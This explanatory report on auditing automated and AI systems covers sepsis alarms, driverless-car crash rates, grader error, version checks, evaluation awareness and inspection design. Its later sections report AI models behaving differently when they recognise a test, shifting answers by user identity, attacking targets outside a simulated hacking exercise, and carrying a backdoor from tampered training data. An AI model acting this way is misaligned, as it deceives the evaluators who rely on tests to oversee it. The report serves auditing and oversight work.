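Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, while the old version ran in the background. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

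For each site, the researchers chose an alert level that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. That level was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's setting. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these levels had sepsis.

The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was ready, because the alarm cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught only about 42% of all cases there (0.60 × 0.70). An auditor should look for exclusions like this before relying on a headline figure.

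The model's measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the new version on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital system. Its AUC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one the hospitals had used to train it, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

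The unit of counting also affects measured performance. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays. When they used one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

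Scoring by stay makes the alarm look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, it counts only the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, which leaves less time for a false alert. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, although a single score per stay may suit decisions such as whether to put a patient on a watchlist.

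Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later, correct ones. A hospital should therefore test the alarm with the muting rule it plans to use. To learn whether the alarm saves lives, it would also have to compare what happens to patients with and without the alarm.

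### What a clean run of tests shows

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

upper limit ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The auditor would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one a day. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests.

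The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real questions are in a language that the testers never tried, and the system gets 10% of those wrong. That alone produces 1,000 failures a day, and more tests in the original languages will not reveal them.

The tests also have to be independent. An auditor might reach 3,000 tests by writing 30 versions of each of 100 scenarios. If all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the auditor has closer to 100 independent tests, and the limit is nearly 3%. Missed failures also raise the limit. If the auditor notices only 60% of failures, the limit becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n.

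The limit applies only to the version the auditor tested, so an update can make the result obsolete. The formula is also of little use when users look for failures on purpose. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can reuse and share it, and an attacker with the weights can use gradients to search for such prompts. An auditor should therefore report the failure rate in ordinary use separately from the results of a deliberate search, and state how much effort the search took.

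### Counting failures after release

An operator can test a system on realistic cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes by running it silently first. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis alarm this way for almost six months before their hospitals decided whether to use it. The alarm scored real patients, but staff did not see the scores. The researchers also calculated its accuracy each week and detected no decline.

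When people act on a system's outputs, they change the evidence of whether those outputs were correct. A common definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so an alert can look correct just because it prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. A correct alert may also look like a false alarm if it leads doctors to treat an infection before it damages any organs.

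The more a system is used, the sooner people can detect a change in its failure rate. Suppose a system normally fails once in 1,000 uses. At 10,000 uses a week, it will average 10 failures, and 20 or more will occur by chance in only about 0.3% of weeks. At 1,000 uses a week, it will average one failure, and two or more will occur by chance in about 26% of weeks. An operator with the lower volume may need months of data, or figures pooled from several sites, to confirm that the failure rate has doubled.

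The operator has to count uses as well as failures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that incident reports on driverless cars help regulators spot safety problems, but that a comparison also requires the number of miles driven.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

American companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but not how far the cars drive. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, publishes its mileage, but other companies publish little or none. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims.

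*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the most useful independent comparison. It compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall (95% interval 60% to 75%), 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix.

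The figure of 64 depends on the researchers' judgement. During those years, companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions from all the companies and kept the 22% they thought a reasonable person would have reported. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had rejected. If 16% of Waymo's 308 rejected driverless crashes belonged in the count, its crash rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

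Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covers many more miles and uses a different human benchmark.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 |
| Waymo crashes with injuries that count | Those a reasonable person would report to the police | Any with a reported injury |
| Human injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |
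| Waymo injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Reduction in injury crashes, San Francisco | 76% | 90% |
| Reduction in injury crashes, all areas | 81% | 82% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo's adjustment for unreported injury crashes raises the human rate by only about half. Most of the difference probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. Both methods are defensible, but comparing the human rate from one with Waymo's rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

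Injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined this effect across all the companies that report crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had people in it. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82%. This is a good reply to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of Waymo's advantage.

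The type of road is harder to rule out. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this.

Comparisons of the worst crashes rest on very few cases. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the Waymo figure comes from three crashes, chance alone means the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

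Deaths are even rarer. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in the same areas had a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 33% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. By the 3/n formula, Waymo's true rate could have been up to 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo has driven much further since, but says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

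Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software, so they might not show that a recent update had made the cars drive worse. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that current data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. The researchers want companies to report mileage monthly and describe crashes with standard codes, since people cannot keep reading every report.

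### Sampling conversations and agent runs

Auditors of language models have more text than people can read, so they usually have to grade a sample of real conversations against a written definition of failure, while protecting users' privacy. The sample should be random rather than drawn from complaints, because someone who receives a convincing wrong answer may never realise it is wrong.

Vadlamani and colleagues note that people use the same model for very different tasks, such as planning lessons and writing software, so auditors need to be careful with overall averages. An auditor can sample extra cases from a rare but risky use, then correct for this by weighting each use by its share of real conversations. Suppose medical questions make up 2% of conversations but half of the sample, and the model fails on 5% of them and on 1% of everything else. The failure rate in the sample is 3%,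 but the rate in real use is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.1%.

For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, the natural unit to grade is a whole run, from the user's request to the final result. The grader should check what happened, for example whether a refund reached the right customer, instead of relying on the agent's summary. The grader should also read the intermediate steps, because an agent can complete its task but delete somebody's files along the way.

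Auditors often use another language model as the grader, and its mistakes affect the estimate. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader flags and f the share of good conversations that it flags by mistake. If it flags a share q of the whole sample, the true failure rate is

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the grader flags 300 of 10,000 conversations, so q is 3%. People who check its work find that s is 80% and f is 2%. The true failure rate is then (3% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or about 1.3%, less than half the rate the grader flagged.

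When failures are rare, a small error in f can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the checkers measured f on 1,000 good conversations, its 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, so the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. The auditor can get a more precise estimate by having people check all 300 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the others. If they find 103 real failures in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated total is about 103 + 0.003 × 9,700, or 132. The estimated rate is again 1.3%, but its interval is now only about 1.1% to 1.9%.

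A grader's errors may also be biased in one direction. Jang used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the crash descriptions and checked the results against separate coded data. The model identified the type of crash correctly 74% of the time. Contact data indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. The operators had written the descriptions, and the model tended to follow their framing even though Jang had instructed it to use only the point of contact. A grader that reads an agent's account of its own work could make the same mistake.

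Jang also added irrelevant details to the crash descriptions, such as that a tow truck had removed the driverless car. The model's judgement of whether the crash was worth reporting to the police changed in about 18% of these tests. An auditor can try similar edits on any AI grader before trusting its totals.

### When to go back to the logs, code or weights

A failure rate does not show why a system fails. An auditor should look for the cause when one more failure would be unacceptable, when the rate rises by more than chance can explain, or when the failures have something in common that the measured outcomes do not explain. If failures are mild and no more frequent than expected, continuing to count them may be enough.

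An investigator has to move quickly because some evidence disappears. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks the evidence by how soon it is lost. A computer may overwrite the model's activations before a request has finished. The full text that the model received, including its instructions and any documents it looked up, is usually lost unless somebody logged it, so operators should set up logging before release. Document collections change from day to day. Weights and training data last longest, but usually the developer keeps them and the people who first notice the harm can't get access.

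Investigators normally start with the logs, which can show which version was running, what input it received and which tools it used. They can then replay the case, several times if the system's answers vary, and change one element at a time. If the failure disappears when a particular document is removed, they may not need access to the model's internals. If the logs show that a safety check did not run, they next read the code around the model. The weights and training data become important when the failure persists with clean inputs and the surrounding software works properly.

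*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a hypothetical case involving a fraudulent financial product. The firm finds a suspicious document, but the document alone does not reproduce the assistant's behaviour, and according to the logs, the policy checks ran as configured. The model's developer then links the behaviour to tampered training examples. The regulator later learns that the developer has already updated the model, which weakens any finding based on the model's outputs.

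An investigator should also consider that there may have been no attack, because a model that works as its developer built it can still do harm. Methods that trace a behaviour to training data are often approximate, so their results are evidence of a cause, not proof. The report should state how confident the investigator is in each finding and what evidence the investigator could not obtain.

After the developer repairs the fault, the count has to start again with the repaired version.

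## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

An auditor's results describe one version of a system under test conditions. The public may see different behavior, either because the developer has changed the system since the audit or because the same system acts differently outside a test.

### How the released system can differ

Outside evaluators often have to work on an unfinished model. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using an early snapshot, and Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later. Apollo Research had three days with what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls a "near-final, representative version" of that model. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) Results from an early version may well hold for the final one, but somebody has to repeat some of the tests on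 the final version to find out.

The software around a model can change even faster. Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later because the company had changed how one group of safeguards behaved. Any test of those safeguards from before the change would have been out of date.

The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, can also affect test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests on the claude.ai website. A test without those instructions would make the model look less safe than it is on claude.ai. The same test might be a fair guide to another company's product if that product uses its own system prompt.

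### Fingerprints, recorded settings and repeat tests

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can identify a model's weights, just as it identifies the software in a secure enclave. One common method, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 characters however large the file is, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. An auditor can record the hash during the audit and later compare it with the hash of the weights in use. If the two match, the weights have not changed.

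Even if the hashes of the weights match, the rest of the system may have changed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so their hashes would match, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. A mismatch can also mislead, because storing the weights less precisely to save computing power changes the hash but may hardly affect the answers. The auditor also needs a reason to believe that the file with the matching hash is the one serving customers. If the developer calculates the hash, the auditor has to trust the developer on this, unless they use a secure enclave or a zero-knowledge proof.

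An auditor can cover the rest of the system by recording its settings: the exact version of the model, the system prompt, the filters, the tools, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. In *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how models respond to different users, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues fixed the version of Anthropic's coding tool and the date that the model saw. For two families of models, they also sent every request to the same hosting company to keep the numerical precision of the weights constant. However, their requests to one Google model went through two Google services.

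Good records of test settings help people find mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on a set of health questions, 19 days after releasing the system card, because it had configured the test wrongly. But a record of the auditor's settings doesn't show what customers receive. The auditor also needs the live product's settings and a log of every later change to check that.

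The most direct check is to sign up for ordinary accounts and repeat some of the tests. This covers the whole system, including parts that the developer forgot to mention. Suppose a model gave a forbidden answer to 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts during the audit, and to 35 of another 1,000 from the same pool through ordinary accounts. The z-score is about 2.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At the same failure rates, 200 prompts per round would produce 4 and then 7 forbidden answers. The z-score would be about 0.9, and the auditor could not distinguish a weaker filter from chance.

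A single account may also be unrepresentative. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and applies extra protections to users it thinks may be under 18. An auditor should therefore use several accounts with different histories, and repeat the tests after each major update. If the results change, the auditor still has to ask the developer which part of the system caused the change.

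Some published results cannot be checked this way. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline figures depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on configurations the public cannot use, and adds that this is common across the industry.

### Models that respond to who is asking

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that met pollution limits in official tests but far exceeded them on the road. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of protecting AI safety tests from similar deception. A developer could build a system to recognise tests, or a model could learn to do so without anyone intending it.

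Zhong and colleagues studied a related problem for the nonprofit lab Transluce, which published the results in August 2026. They wanted to know whether a model's answers depend on who it thinks is asking, even when the task has nothing to do with that person. They used 280 identities in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
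- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline.

The researchers gave Claude each person's email address, name and occupation in the format that Anthropic's coding tool uses. They set it four tasks of about 100 items each. Claude had to predict what it would do in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

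The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell 1.4 percentage points from the baseline, its estimated chance of solving the hard problems fell 1.5 points, and its grades fell 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Claude also reasoned before responding to the borderline requests 10 percentage points more often. The invented colleagues had a similar but weaker effect, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

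Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its predicted actions fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated requests from the linguist Emily Bender as suspicious 14 points more often. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment.

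They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered confidence in 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated the test with the full range of identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again had most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked 45th.

Older models often mentioned the person in their written reasoning. In the tests with Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. An auditor who relied on a model's written reasoning would therefore miss the effect in some of the newest models. Claude still showed the effect with its reasoning turned off.

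Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that had not, so their averages probably overstate how much identity matters in general. They mostly measured what models reported about themselves, not how well the models did important work. For the two Claude Sonnet models in the main experiment, they could see only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the user.

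Logging in with a private email address does not reliably avoid the problem. Zhong and colleagues note that a model may also find the user's name in files it can open, or recognise some people from their writing style. Using a fresh account on a computer with no personal details may reduce the effect. Anyone using a model to grade another model's answers should take the same precaution, since the grades changed too. Auditors should also test some cases with the names of real people and companies, because tests with invented names could miss behaviour that depends on whom the model recognises.

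### What system cards report about evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports an early example from 2025, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers that it thought they were testing it. Recent system cards give figures for evaluation awareness, but they count different things.

| Model | Tests | Evidence counted | Share of cases | Earlier model |
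| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, extra-high reasoning effort | Written reasoning | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | Written reasoning | 50.6% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal activity that an AI judge linked to a choice the model made | 43% | 35% (Mythos 5.1) |

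The two developers' figures cannot show whose model is better at recognising tests. Astra mentioned being in a test over four times as often in Apollo's tests as in the replayed tasks, so the choice of test greatly affects the rate. Because Apollo had little time and saw high rates of recognition, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

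The Mythos 5.2 figures come from a system card quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, where cheema (2026) criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows that recognition influenced some choice in 43% of cases, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, cannot correct the results for it.

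A model that recognizes a test can distort the results in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. The second possibility complicates a test of Astra by the UK AI Security Institute. During simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case.

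Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour usually changes when it recognises a test. Apollo and OpenAI's experiment on o3 found that editing test-related passages in the model's reasoning changed its rate of covert misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%. Auditors should measure the effect for each model rather than assume that a model which recognises a test will behave differently.

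### What an auditor can do about it

The auditor can start by making the test cases more realistic. Many auditors use a language model to write them. But when UK AISI, the British institute that tested Astra, studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, it found that people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones. Impossible tasks can also reveal that the system is being tested. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, much of Astra's reasoning about how OpenAI would judge it was about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

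Real tasks are a good source of test cases. For the replay in the table, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step and had the new model write that step. Another model simulated the software tools so that the test could not damage real systems. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed an AI judge each original alongside its replay. The judge mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

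Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in these replays. The reduction was about 57% after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, so those tasks don't seem to explain the improvement. It could still depend on the models recognizing tests without saying so in their reasoning.

An auditor can avoid simulation by sampling conversations from real use. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is skeptical of having people evaluate random conversations because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

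Chiodo is right that ordinary use is the best evidence of ordinary behaviour. But sampling can't begin until people are using the system, and it will usually miss rare problems. If a dangerous failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has only about a 3% chance of including it. Steinhardt's objection is therefore a good reason to keep designing tests for situations that have not yet arisen. Auditors can use samples to check whether the results of those tests hold in practice.

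Unannounced tests fall between the two. The auditor chooses the cases but sends them through ordinary accounts at times the developer does not know. This may also discourage the developer from preparing specially for the test. However, the model may still detect the test, because an odd prompt is just as odd when it comes from an ordinary account.

An auditor can measure the effect of recognition by running the same cases with and without a sign that they are a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose a cue that had looked revealing in earlier tests, so the size of the drop may not be typical. The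 models may also have suspected a test without the extra line, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

The auditor can also compare failure rates in the audit with those in real use. If a model deletes files without permission in 1 of 1,000 test runs but in 5 of 1,000 similar runs by customers, the test understates the failure rate in real use. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, or the customers' tasks may have been harder, so the auditor should match the tasks as closely as possible before concluding that the model recognised the test.

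With white-box access, an auditor can look for signs that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't write that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the activations of six models, and in every model the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. But a probe may only be detecting differences in style between the two sets of prompts, and it cannot show whether recognizing the test affected the model's answer. An auditor can learn more by changing the activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

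If all of these methods are inconclusive, the auditor can refuse to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

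## Designing inspections that change what developers do

A developer that expects an inspection may take more care, which can make an AI system safer before any inspector arrives. An inspection can also make no difference, or lead the developer to neglect whatever the inspector will not check. The result depends largely on what the inspector measures and what the developer stands to lose.

### A simple model of deterrence

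Suppose a developer can save an amount g by skimping on safety work. An inspector visits with probability p and, if the developer has skimped, detects this with probability d. The developer then loses an amount F. If it cares only about money, it will do the work properly when the expected loss from skimping is at least as large as the saving:

p × d × F ≥ g

If a violation saves a developer $2 million and being caught costs it $10 million, an inspector who detects 40% of violations has to visit at least half of all developers to deter them, because 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million is $2 million. An inspector who detects 80% needs to visit only a quarter. If being caught costs only $1 million, no inspection rate is high enough, since even a developer certain to be caught would gain $1 million. The table shows the share of developers that the inspector must visit to deter a violation that saves $2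 million.

| Loss if caught | Inspector detects 40% of violations | Inspector detects 80% of violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 50% | 25% |
| $5 million | 100% | 50% |
| $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

Deeper access deters by raising d. Che and colleagues, for instance, recovered far more hazardous knowledge by altering a model than by prompting it. An inspector who could only send prompts would be unlikely to catch a developer that had merely suppressed such knowledge rather than removed it.

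Deeper inspections usually cost more, so they are not always the better choice. Suppose a black-box inspection costs $100,000 and detects 40% of violations, while one with access to the weights and records costs $250,000 and detects 80%. If the regulator gave half the developers a black-box inspection, or a quarter of them the deeper one, a violator would face a 20% chance of being caught. With a $10 million loss for those caught, the expected loss would be $2 million. The black-box inspections would be slightly cheaper, at an average of $50,000 per developer instead of $62,500. But if they detected only 10% of violations, even inspecting every developer would not bring the chance of being caught to 20%, and a second identical inspection would probably miss the same faults. To keep the expected loss at $2 million, the regulator would then need deeper access or a larger penalty.

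Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence. If an inspector wrongly faults a careful developer with probability w, being careful no longer fully protects the developer, and the condition becomes p × (d − w) × F ≥ g. With d at 80% and w at 20%, the inspector in the first example has to visit a third of developers instead of a quarter. This matters for AI because it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out.

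### Reputation, liability and repeated inspections

A fine is only part of what a developer can lose. If the fine is $1 million and customers who read the inspector's report would take away another $9 million in business, the developer stands to lose $10 million. A rule can therefore deter developers even when its fine alone is too small to do so. This works only if someone publishes the report and customers care about the fault and can go elsewhere.

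Liability discourages skimping partly without inspectors, because people who are harmed may sue. If a developer saves $2 million by skimping but expects to pay $1 million in damages, inspections have to offset only the other $1 million. But an inspector's report can help people who sue. A developer may therefore try to avoid an audit or keep the results secret, even if it would fix any faults found when nobody could use them against it in court.

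Repeating inspections every year deters more if later inspectors can still discover old violations. Otherwise repetition alone adds no deterrence, because a developer that skimps every year also saves every year. Suppose inspectors visit a quarter of developers each year and detect 40% of violations at those they visit, so a violation has a 10% chance of being discovered in any one year. If being caught costs the developer $10 million, the expected loss from a violation that can be discovered for only one year is $1 million. If records keep it discoverable for five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and the expected loss to $4.1 million. This assumes that each year's chance of discovery is independent, which is optimistic if inspectors always use the same methods. The increase is still a good reason to require developers to keep old test results and model versions.

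### What happened after researchers named companies

Concern for reputation alone seems to have prompted some companies that sold face-analysis software to act. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They published the error rates with the companies' names. The products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin.

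*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on new versions of the three products and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate, second study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
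| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The researchers needed only black-box access and had no power to fine anyone. All three named companies improved and then did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. The publicity probably contributed, but the study was not an experiment, because nobody had chosen at random which companies to name. Without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody could tell how much they had improved over the same period. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, so they may have improved more on the test photographs than in ordinary use.

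This sort of pressure works well against faults that an outsider can easily demonstrate and a newspaper can explain in a sentence. It is less useful against faults that only someone with access to the weights or internal records can find.

### Why lenders test for bias

Evidence about routine inspections comes from American lending, where financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can send examiners to a lender's offices to look for discrimination even if no one has complained. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints to enforce the law against job discrimination.

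Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, about how lenders check their algorithms. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for compliance. Interviewees said examinations drove the testing more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said the lender searched for less discriminatory models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of the litigation risk. The lender went through such exams "all the time", according to the lawyer, so p in the deterrence model is high. Lawsuits over a biased model are much less certain, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the lender treated everyone else.

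An interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and doubted that insurers would do it unless required to. This comparison with lenders is suggestive, but it rests on one person's experience. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have given a flattering account of their own work. The interviews are good evidence about why lenders test, but they do not show how much the testing helped borrowers.

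A regulator can also withdraw the threat. After the interviews, the Bureau announced that it would no longer supervise for bias based on statistical evidence alone. It later finalised a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that the rule does not settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. Lenders therefore still face some risk of lawsuits, but much less risk that an examiner will ask about unequal results. If examinations were the main reason lenders tested for bias, many will probably test less, but the interviews took place too early to show whether they have.

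### How inspections misdirect effort

Developers have limited staff and money, so rewarding one kind of work can draw effort away from another. The economists Holmström and Milgrom set out this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

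Suppose a developer has 100 days of staff time to divide between training its model to refuse dangerous requests, which the inspector tests, and protecting the weights from theft, which the inspector does not check. Let the public benefit of each task be the square root of the days spent on it, so that each extra day helps less than the one before. Without an inspection, the developer values the tasks equally and spends 50 days on each, for a total benefit of √50 + √50, or about 14.1.

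If the prospect of inspection makes refusal training three times as valuable to the developer, the developer will choose the split that maximises 3√a + √b, where a is the number of days spent on refusals and b the number spent on security. That split is 90 days on refusals and 10 on security. The benefit from refusal training rises by about a third, which is all the inspector sees, but the total benefit falls to √90 + √10, or about 12.6. The public would gain only if the inspection also persuaded the developer to spend more than 125 days in total, up from 100.

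If the inspector can measure both tasks, one remedy is to pick one at random and keep the choice secret until the visit. The inspection then gives the developer no reason to favor one task over the other. If the inspector cannot measure security at all, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests attaching a smaller reward to the task that is easy to measure.

Lending shows signs of the same problem. Fair lending law covers many characteristics, including age, but one engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly covered race and sex. Firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the others because they believed regulators were satisfied. Testing also depended on which methods were available. Lenders had an accepted way to estimate race but none for disability, and one interviewee found disability data much harder to collect.

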